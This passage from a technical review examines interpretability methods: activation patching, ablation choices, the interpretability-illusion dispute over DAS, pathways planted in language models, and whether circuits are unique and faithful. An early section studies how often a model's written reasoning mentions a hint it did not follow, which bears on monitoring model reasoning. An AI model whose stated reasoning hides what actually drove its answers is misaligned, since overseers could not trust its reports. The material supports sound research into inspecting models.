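*R* = (*m* patched − *m* hinted) / (*m* clean − *m* hinted),

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. A site that carries the professor's influence should have a higher *R* in changed cases than in controls, where the claim was present but the answer stayed the same.

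The main search compared 33 changed cases with 33 matched controls, after excluding outputs that had reached the length limit. It covered 144 sites, across six layers and the last 24 token positions of the input. Some sites restored more in the changed cases, but the researchers had chosen those sites from the same data. The controls had higher average restoration when the researchers patched the selected sites together, and also when they chose sites on some changed cases and tested them on others. None of the study's seven tests established greater restoration in the changed cases.

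This doesn't show that the influence has no specific location, partly because *R* is hard to compare between the two groups. Suppose the claim lowers *m* from 4 to −2 in a changed case and a patch raises it to 1, recovering 3 of the 6 points, so *R* is 0.5. In a control, the claim might lower *m* only from 4 to 3, and a patch that raises it by 1 point gives an *R* of 1. The control's *R* is twice as high, although the patch raised *m* by only a third as much. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that, because the denominators differ and *R* is limited to between 0 and 1, the negative results can't show that the mechanism is weaker in the changed cases. Comparing the raw changes in *m* would instead favor the changed cases, since they usually have more to recover.

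In a related analysis, another language model was given the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer for 11 changed cases and 11 controls, and it classified all 22 correctly. But every changed case ended with the hinted answer and every control with the correct one, so a rule using only the final answer did equally well. The test therefore provides no evidence that the written reasoning helped the model classify the cases.

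The controls also show why a mention of the hint is weak evidence that it influenced the answer. Of 30 traces with clear labels, 22 (73%) mentioned the professor's claim. Only 9 of the 30 were changed cases, so at least 13 of the 21 controls mentioned the claim even though it hadn't changed the answer. The researchers had selected these traces for high restoration, so they aren't a random sample. Still, a faithfulness rate calculated only from switched answers would leave out all 21 controls, which provide the evidence that the model often mentions a hint it doesn't follow.

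Unchanged answers are the right controls for testing whether a site has more influence when the professor's claim succeeds. To test whether the site is specific to professors, the natural controls are questions where something else led the model to the same wrong option. Li, Ma and colleagues also ran prompts in which the user favoured that option instead of a professor. Cases where the model switched to it under those prompts would be outcome-conditioned controls. Their larger drops in *m* would make *R* easier to compare, provided there were enough of them.

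## When a patch gives the right answer, did it use the model's own mechanism?

In the experiment with the professor's claim, the patch replaced an activation with its value from a run without the claim. A researcher could instead have inserted zeros, an average or a value from a noisy run, and each would test something different.

### What goes in place of the activation

| Replacement | What a change in the output shows |
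| --- | --- |
| Zeros | The model needs this activation to be something other than zero |
| The average over many prompts | The model needs whatever sets this prompt apart from the average one |
| The value from a run with random noise added to the input | The model needs information that the noise destroyed |
| The value from a matched prompt with another answer | The model needs information that differs between the two prompts |

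*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since nothing makes it neutral for the model. An average is closer to what later layers normally receive. The choice matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled grammar-related units in several language models, once with zeros and once with averages. In most of the models, the average activations were close to zero, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, which much of the research on circuits uses, many averages are far from zero, and the correlation was 0.541. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a ranking of GPT-2's attention heads based on disabling one head at a time scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with averages.

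An average also depends on which prompts go into it. If the model answers all of them correctly, the average keeps whatever the component does every time the model succeeds. Inserting this average then removes only what varies from one success to another.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if the noise is slightly too weak, the model may still answer correctly, which leaves the patch nothing to restore. They recommend matched prompts, because the researcher controls what differs. In the sentence about Mary and John, for example, John gives a drink to someone and the model should say "Mary". Replacing the names throughout shows where the model represents them, while replacing only the second "John" with "Alice" shows how the model detects that a name occurs twice.

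The direction of the patch can also change which heads seem to matter. Suppose the model needs information from both head A and head B. Restoring one head in a run with the wrong answer leaves the answer wrong, so neither head seems to matter. Corrupting one head in a run with the right answer makes the answer wrong, so both seem to matter. If either head is enough by itself, both seem to matter when restored and neither seems to matter when corrupted.

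Only a matched prompt gives the researcher a specific new answer to look for. If a patch changes the model's output from "Mary" to "John", the model seems to store the relevant information at the patched location. But the patch may have produced "John" through a mechanism that the model never uses without the patch.

### A route that ordinary inputs never use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the problem with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged. An input of *x* sets the units to (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3. Only unit 3 carries the input to the output, because unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

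A patch can replace part of an activation by changing it along a single direction. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches in values from a run on the input 5.

| Run | Hidden units | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary run on 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Ordinary run on 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Run on 1, with unit 3 patched | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Run on 1, patched along a direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

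The last patch works because the two ordinary runs differ by 4 on unit 1 and not at all on unit 2. Patching along the mixed direction spreads that difference evenly, adding 2 to each unit. This activates unit 2, which produces the right answer while unit 3 still holds the old value. Makelov and colleagues call unit 2 a dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The model solves the task partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They looked for this information with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the expected answer. They trained one direction in the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and one in the residual stream just after it. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above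 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the patch replaced | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

An MLP in this model has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix turns their values into 768 output numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity therefore have no effect on the output, just as unit 1 has none in the small network. The trained direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part, but the one in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so there they removed the part that three name mover heads cannot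 read.)

They even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is not evidence that the MLP had learned anything about names. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

The same effect may explain why Meng and colleagues' fact-editing method, which changes the weights of one MLP, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found patches along one direction that closely matched these edits. Without the disconnected part, the patches scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new fact.

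### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called their result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, rejected that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

Wu and colleagues argued that the test for an illusion, removing the disconnected part, also rejects good explanations. In the small network, unit 3 is the correct explanation, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect survives. The loss occurs because the vector is now shorter. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a direction of length 1, and at that length the same vector gives 5, the full effect. (Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger.) Their broader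 point still holds for this network, because the mixed direction and unit 3 both become multiples of (0, 2, 1) when their disconnected parts are removed, so the test can't distinguish them. In a real MLP with 768 outputs, different directions usually remain different after this removal.

The objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of these prompts right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any structure. They add that the percentage reduction can be misleading, because a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50%. In the actual experiment, the average odds in favour of the right name started at about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log odds lowers them to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial shift but doesn't change the answer.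 Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that three such components together would change it.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiment with facts because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This training may have produced a direction that only returns the other prompt's answer.

These objections reflect a disagreement about what counts as a part of the model. The MLP may contain two subspaces that carry the names' positions and whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in one MLP after another. But they acknowledge that their argument treats components such as MLPs as meaningful units. In the small network, rotating the coordinates makes the mixed direction look like the working one. Wu and colleagues regard all this as ordinary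 geometry, which a good method should discover.

Whichever label is better, it is useful to compare the patched run with ordinary runs that give the same output. In every ordinary run where the small network outputs 5, unit 2 is at zero, while in the patched run it is at 2. The patch therefore shows that unit 2 can produce the answer, but not that the network ever uses it.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

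Patching unit 3 also creates a state that no input produces, (1, 0, 5), but this is harmless because unit 1 has no effect on the output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common intervention methods move activations away from their natural distribution. They distinguish harmless divergence, which doesn't affect the rest of the computation, from pernicious divergence, which activates hidden pathways.

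Distance from natural states does not reliably distinguish harmless states from pernicious ones. In the small network, natural states lie on the line (*x*, 0, *x*). The pernicious state (3, 2, 1) is closer to that line than the harmless state (1, 0, 5), at a distance of 2.45 compared with 2.83.

Grant and colleagues show that even a patch built from simple averages can give the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't use on natural inputs. In their example, a network has to tell class A from class B. One kind of class-A input activates unit 1, another kind activates unit 2, and class-B inputs activate nothing. They subtract the average class-B activation from the average class-A activation and add the difference to two class-B inputs. Both switch to class A, so a researcher who recorded only the answers would count two successes. But one switches through unit 1, as some class-A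 inputs do, while the other switches through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input of either class.

A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the same patched state gives class A in one context and an unrelated class C in another, even though natural inputs would not give C there.

Whether divergence does harm depends on the claim. An unusual route may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction can control the output, as it often is in steering, but the route matters if the claim is that the model uses the direction without intervention. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones with the same intended properties. In a synthetic task, they trained DAS using only a version of this penalty, not the network's answers. One measure of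 divergence was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy was no lower. But they had no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

### Planting pathways in real models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which patches succeed for the wrong reason, so a method for detecting them can't be checked against known cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by building hidden pathways into GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly by a clear margin.

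Each altered model has 24 extra units. Each unit measures the input to a later MLP along a chosen direction and fires only when that value exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold above the value for any benchmark prompt, so the units never fire on these prompts and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention can make the units fire by pushing activations past the threshold.

The pathways come in four families. Silent pathways consist of new neurons. Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron, and distributed pathways drive 64. In-range pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each one within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

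Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, most of them on altered models. The interventions included patches of whole activations, average differences at various strengths, and directions trained with DAS. On an altered model, it is easy to check whether a successful intervention relied on the planted pathways by switching them off. If the answer then flips back, the intervention was a wrong-mechanism success.

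### The clamping test

A researcher studying an ordinary model has no such switch. Liu and Chen propose a four-step test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), that needs only the model and a set of natural prompts.

1. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron over natural runs that give that answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Apply the intervention and note the answer and its margin, which is the difference between the two answers' scores.
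3. Repeat the run with every later neuron clamped to its recorded range for that answer, layer by layer, so that later layers receive the clamped values.
4. Divide the margin lost by the median margin on natural prompts, counting any gain as zero.

In symbols,

HPC = max(0, margin with the intervention − margin with clamping) / median natural margin,

where the margin counts as negative if clamping reverses the answer. Suppose a patch produces "she" with a margin of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the median natural margin is 3. HPC is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so activity outside the normal range supplied as much of the decision as a typical prompt provides in total. If clamping changes nothing, HPC is zero, however unusual the patched activation was.

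The natural runs in the first step are an outcome-conditioned control set because they all give the same answer as the patched run. Ranges taken from all prompts would be more permissive, since a neuron normally active only before "he" could help produce "she" and still pass.

### How conditioning on success changes the verdict

Liu and Chen compared this test with simpler methods that measure distance. One measures how far the patched activation is from its nearest natural neighbour, and another measures how far the activity in later layers is from natural activity. They scored each method by AUROC (the AUC used earlier for probes), where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the AUROC ranges for the silent, hijack and distributed families.

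| Method | All interventions | Successful interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance at the patched site, "he" or "she" task | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.21 to 0.44 |
| Distance in later layers, both tasks | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| Clamping test, both tasks | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.82 to 1.00 |

Among successful interventions, distance in later layers is sometimes little better than chance, although it looks nearly perfect when validated on all interventions. Distance at the patched site is worse than chance among successes, so successes that use the wrong mechanism tend to look more natural than those that use the model's own.

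This may be because, as Liu and Chen suggest, a planted pathway can change the decision after a small push, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. This is the collider pattern again. A large push and an active pathway both cause success, so among successes, cases without the pathway tend to have had the larger push. Selecting on success is appropriate here, because a researcher who wants to know whether a successful patch is genuine has to compare it with other successes. But it would be a mistake to set a threshold using all interventions and then apply it to the successes.

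The two columns differ in label as well as selection. Over all interventions, the methods had to identify cases where the pathways supplied more than half the margin. Among successes, they had to meet a stricter condition and identify cases where the answer depended entirely on the pathways. Some of the drop may come from that change. In a separate experiment on a small artificial network, Liu and Chen used the same label in both comparisons. Nearest-neighbour distance still fell, but by much less, from 0.65 to 0.59, while the clamping test went from 0.93 to 0.94.

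The clamping test's good scores also come from the pathways it suits best. For the silent family, clamping the new neurons to their natural range sets them to zero, which is nearly the same operation that defines the correct label. In-range pathways are a harder test. On those pathways, the score among successes was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it was 0.94 on the "is" or "are" task but 0.54 on the other.

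A variant of the test first moves each layer's activity towards similar natural activity, which can detect unusual combinations. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task. On the "he" or "she" task, it scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so in-range pathways remain an unsolved problem.

Individual results can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the clamping test's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Averages over many experiments are more reliable, although the experiments share prompts.

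### Trained directions find the planted route

DAS searches for any direction that produces the expected answer, so it may find a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen trained it on models with the three easier families and measured how many of its successes got more than half their margin from the planted pathways.

| Model | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 90% to 95% | 0.2% to 7% |
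| Pythia-1.4B | 81% to 91% | 17% to 26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86% to 97% | 46% to 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% to 100% | 47% to 76% |

A high success rate for a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that it matches the model's own mechanism. The "is" or "are" results are better in every model, probably because the natural signal for that task is strong enough to compete with the planted one. Liu and Chen also tested directions trained before the planting, applying them at up to four times their normal strength. The planted pathways still dominated 31% to 77% of those directions' successes on the "he" or "she" task.

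These percentages don't show how common hidden pathways are, because Liu and Chen planted the pathways and made them powerful. Overshooting the natural range by one standard deviation shifts the margin by about 3. In-range pathways were harder to exploit, and dominated only 6% to 25% of DAS successes on the "he" or "she" task.

In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers largely solved the problem. The share of successes on that task that relied on planted pathways fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't help when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions that carry the model's normal signal. Fewer interventions then succeeded, but at least 92% of those that did still relied on planted pathways.

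In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trace a related problem to the DAS training objective, which usually rewards larger effects without limit. DAS can therefore select a direction that, when patched, changes the output more than patching the whole activation does. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In a small Qwen model, patching one trained direction just before the output had three times the effect of changing the entire input. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the input instead removed most of the excess.

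This suggests patching the whole activation at the same site as a simple control. It involves no training, so it can't exploit the objective. In the GPT-2 experiment by Makelov and colleagues, patching the trained MLP direction had an effect of 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP activation had an effect of −8%. If effects added, the rest of the MLP would contribute about −55%. But the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, also had a larger effect than the whole activation at its site (140.7% compared with 123.6%). When a direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, its measured effect is therefore inflated, but this doesn't prove that the direction is the wrong one.

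### Models with nothing planted

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the four models with no planted pathways, counting a success as suspicious if HPC was above 1. For whole-activation patches, average differences and ordinary DAS directions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious for any combination of model and task.

The exception came from Qwen, when Liu and Chen searched for directions that excluded the main direction of variation and the one DAS normally finds. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of 154 successes (32%) were suspicious, all from the final token at one layer. Ordinary DAS had only 2 suspicious cases in 808 successes at that site, so the high rate isn't typical of successful interventions there. But the high rate comes from only three random seeds, and Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they can't switch off a pathway they didn't plant. Clamping can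 also disturb later components and make the answer seem more dependent on unusual activity than it was.

In Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of restricted search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of the 2,232 successes was suspicious. The simplest explanation is that the model's normal signal extends beyond the excluded directions. That is closer to the view of Wu and colleagues, who expect information to be spread widely.

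The low rates have two limits. In the altered models, a threshold of 1 caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the easier families but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways. The test could therefore miss a model's reliance on unusual combinations of normal-looking neurons. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, so it doesn't cover routes through attention or other positions.

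The results don't settle the original dispute either, because Makelov and colleagues' main example was inside an MLP, and Liu and Chen patched the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had already recommended working in the residual stream because they considered it less prone to illusions.

### What one patch at a time cannot distinguish

Even if every patch uses the model's normal components, the results may fit more than one account of how those components combine. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) address this in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* by looking at which internal states an experiment reaches.

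Suppose head A feeds head B, and the numbers *a* and *b* summarise their outputs. Both are zero in the normal run, and when the researcher changes A, *b* always settles at *a*/2. Under one hypothesis, the model's output is *a* + *b*. Another hypothesis adds an interaction term, making the output *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*/2).

| Patch | *a* | *b* | Output without the interaction | Output with it |
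| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Patching one head at a time cannot separate these hypotheses, because the interaction is zero in every state that such patches produce. If we allow all formulas with terms up to cubic, two heads give 10 independent terms. Single patches determine 7 combinations of them, which leaves 3 of the 10 (30%) undetermined. With five heads connected in the same linear way, 40 of 56 remain undetermined (71.4%). When a softmax connects two heads, no interaction of this kind can go undetected.

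Real models are less regular. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches never left a cubic interaction completely undetermined, but often gave only weak evidence about it. In 171 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both sites together. To check that this wasn't true of any arbitrary interaction, they compared it with 200 random ones in each run, and it ranked above at least 95% of them in 180 runs.

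The comparison also shows why controls need the same range of strengths. At first, the single patches went up to 1.5 times the normal change, while the joint patches stopped at 1. In 105 of the 185 runs, there seemed to be an interaction that single patches revealed better than joint patches did. Matching the strengths left only 9 such runs.

Kadu and colleagues propose a direct test of whether B's effect stays the same when A changes. It uses four runs:

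contrast = (both changed) − (only A changed, B held at its normal output) − (only B changed) + (neither changed).

In the example, the contrast is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 without the interaction and 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 + 0 = 1 with it. The run that holds B fixed is essential because B would otherwise respond to the change in A.

The test on the Mary and John task used the name mover heads as B and the heads that reduce their attention to the repeated name as A. In a typical run, the contrast was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest value within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat with 24 new prompts also found small contrasts in all eight sentence templates. For these heads, adding the separate effects is a good approximation when the experiment sets the name mover's output directly. The test doesn't cover the main way the earlier heads influence a name mover, which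 is by changing where it attends.

Kadu and colleagues also ran early heads with no known role in the task as controls, but the comparison was inconclusive. Only 111 of the 268 control contrasts clearly exceeded numerical noise, compared with all 281 of the other contrasts. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads were in layers 0 to 3 and the heads under study were in layers 7 and 8.

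## Should a circuit be compared with random circuits or with others that work as well?

Researchers who test a whole circuit rather than single heads usually draw random circuits of the same size and count how many are as faithful as the candidate. These unconditioned controls can show that the candidate is better than an arbitrary part of the model, but not that it is better than other circuits a search could have found.

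### What random circuits rule out

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison into a formal test of sufficiency. The null hypothesis is that

P(the candidate is more faithful than a random circuit) < *q*,

with *q* set to 0.9. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them. A second test, for partial necessity, compares the damage from removing the candidate with the damage from removing a random circuit. The random circuits can come from the whole model or only from the part outside the candidate.

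Shi and colleagues studied six published circuits. Two were synthetic, in models compiled from a known program. The other four were for the Mary and John task, for repeating a sequence seen earlier in the prompt (induction), for completing "The war lasted from the year 1673 to the year 16" with a later year (Greater-Than), and for predicting variable names in Python code documentation (Docstring).

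They also ran three stricter tests, all of which the synthetic circuits passed. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. Independence requires the model's scores with the circuit removed to be unrelated to the full model's scores. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections on randomly added paths.

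| Circuit | Beats random circuits containing this share of the model | Strict tests passed | Removal does more damage than removing a random circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greater-Than | 90% | None | Yes |
| Mary and John | 90% | None | Yes |
| Induction | 30% | Independence, minimality | Yes |
| Docstring | 30% | Minimality | Only if the random circuit comes from outside it |

The two circuits that did best against random ones failed every strict test. Removing about half of the connections in the Greater-Than circuit, or a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, reduced faithfulness only slightly. Model size explains part of the pattern, because the induction and Docstring circuits come from much smaller models, where a random circuit is more likely to contain the whole candidate circuit.

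Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it. For the Greater-Than circuit and the Mary and John circuit, replacing only the circuit's activations with values from a matched prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits still supports the modest claim that its faithfulness is "not due to random chance", which is how Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used the comparison in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. It does not support the claim that the circuit is the model's mechanism for the task.

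### Seventy-five circuits with the same score

Comparing circuits with random ones is least informative when every candidate passes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that repeat a word sequence from earlier in the prompt. They ran the search three times on each model for each of four word-frequency bands and a mixed condition, which gave 75 circuits. Every circuit beat all 100 random sets of connections of the same size.

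All 75 therefore ranked at the 100th percentile, although they were not equally faithful. KL divergence, which measures how far a circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, ranged from 0.21 to 0.71. The random sets were easy to beat because they did not have to form connected paths. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits kept 2.8% of the connections on average. The standard copying mechanism passes information through two attention heads in turn, which takes at least three connections. A random set the size of these circuits contains any particular three-connection path about once in 46,000 draws. The candidates also came from a search, while the random sets did not. A selection-matched null would remove this imbalance.

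Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether the model handles rare and common words through different mechanisms. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average only 36.6% of their combined connections, but two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from the search itself.

The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, average accuracy was 88% on the band used to find the circuit and 86% on the others. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that differ in structure with no reliable sign that they compute different things.

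One apparent counterexample may be due to differences in circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words, but the rare-word circuits were also larger. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are", rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models. Comparisons between circuits therefore need to match them on size.

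A finding of no difference also needs evidence that the method could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to answer by copying from the prompt or by using a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, disabling components confirmed that the two rules used different parts. Circuits for one rule scored 99.9% on that rule and 57.7% on the other, where guessing gives 50%. The method can therefore detect a large difference, but it might miss a subtle one in a language model, partly because it keeps or drops each connection at all token positions at once.

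### Equally faithful circuits as controls

For a circuit, the outcome is reproducing the full model's behaviour on the task. An outcome-conditioned control set therefore consists of other circuits of the same size that do this equally well. The researcher can check whether they share components with the candidate and, if not, whether they carry out the same algorithm. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found served as approximate controls of this kind for one another. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of copying had connections that appeared in every condition. The results are therefore consistent with the general account of how the model copies, but not with a claim that one particular set of connections is the mechanism.

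Random draws rarely produce circuits that work as well as the one being tested, so researchers have to search for them. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2. Their method learns which connections to keep, with penalties for keeping too many and for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. It sets everything outside the circuit to zero.

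| | First circuit | Second circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. This overlap is small, but about twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share. As more circuits were compared, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with only three connections, and after ruling out any one of the three, they could still find other circuits that worked.

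Chen and colleagues argue that these alternatives are not like backup heads, because they coexist in the normal model. The last row of the table complicates that view, because removing the first circuit lowers accuracy to about the level of guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remain. Either the shared connections matter to both circuits, or other parts of the model interfere once the first circuit is gone. In both cases, the two circuits are not fully independent.

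A circuit may also succeed through the wrong mechanism. Accuracy here requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, zeroing puts the model in an unnatural state, and the search covers about 32,500 connections. Grouping prompts by mechanism would not help, because both circuits work on the same prompts.

### When several algorithms fit

Circuits with different components may carry out the same algorithm, but faithfulness doesn't guarantee that they do. A network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, might check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and return true if either holds. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

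In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions like this one. The networks were small enough to search exhaustively, and the one in the XOR example had two hidden layers of three neurons. Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. More than one algorithm scored perfectly under intervention, and the same algorithm could fit in several places in the network.

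They call such explanations non-identifiable, a statistical term for cases where the data and assumptions do not determine a unique answer. Because the search was exhaustive, the result doesn't depend on a search method that might have missed the best circuit. However, the networks were tiny and may not resemble language models.

Méloux and colleagues say that an explanation may not always need to be unique. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a model could be enough for that purpose, but understanding how the model reaches its answers requires stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that agree. An equally faithful alternative circuit is therefore a much bigger problem for the claim that the model uses a particular circuit than for the claim that this circuit is enough to do the task.

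### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Choosing equally faithful controls requires a trustworthy measure of faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the usual scores identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They replaced some components of known circuits with the same number from elsewhere in the model. The swaps ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit, and they kept every altered circuit, however badly it performed.

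They scored each circuit's faithfulness by KL divergence on 100 prompts, filling in the rest of the model with values from other prompts, averages or zeros. They then measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts, always using values from other prompts. For Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits.

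| Task | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zeros, the Greater-Than ranking was slightly worse than chance, and the preferred circuit in a misranked pair was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. The results in the first column are less alarming. That ranking has an advantage because the test on new prompts uses the same kind of replacement. Half of its misrankings involved a difference of 1 point or less, and on 100 prompts many differences that small could be noise.

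The problem also affects circuits that researchers would find in practice. Geng and colleagues ran four automated search methods on the same tasks. Even with values from other prompts, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, although the average shortfall was only 1 to 2 points.

They attribute the misrankings to replacing the rest of the model, which changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the replacements, rather than because it reproduces what the model normally does. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference of at least 0.5 points that were also misranked on the new prompts. They restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model, without changing either circuit, and looked for a restoration that gave the better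 circuit the higher faithfulness score.

This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, both on the prompts used for the search and on the new ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals, typically 17 connections, was enough. The replacements therefore contributed to these errors. But the search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so the 96 successes would be less impressive if the same search could overturn correct rankings just as easily. Geng and colleagues also warn that restored signals may supply information the circuit could not compute itself, so they don't propose restoration as a new score.

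Matching circuits on faithfulness brings these errors into the control set. Two Greater-Than circuits with the same score under zero ablation may differ greatly in how well they reproduce the model's answers, and a good alternative may be excluded because it scores poorly under zero ablation. Scores also depend on which connections are kept. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of one incomplete circuit in Pythia-1.4B by 85 points.

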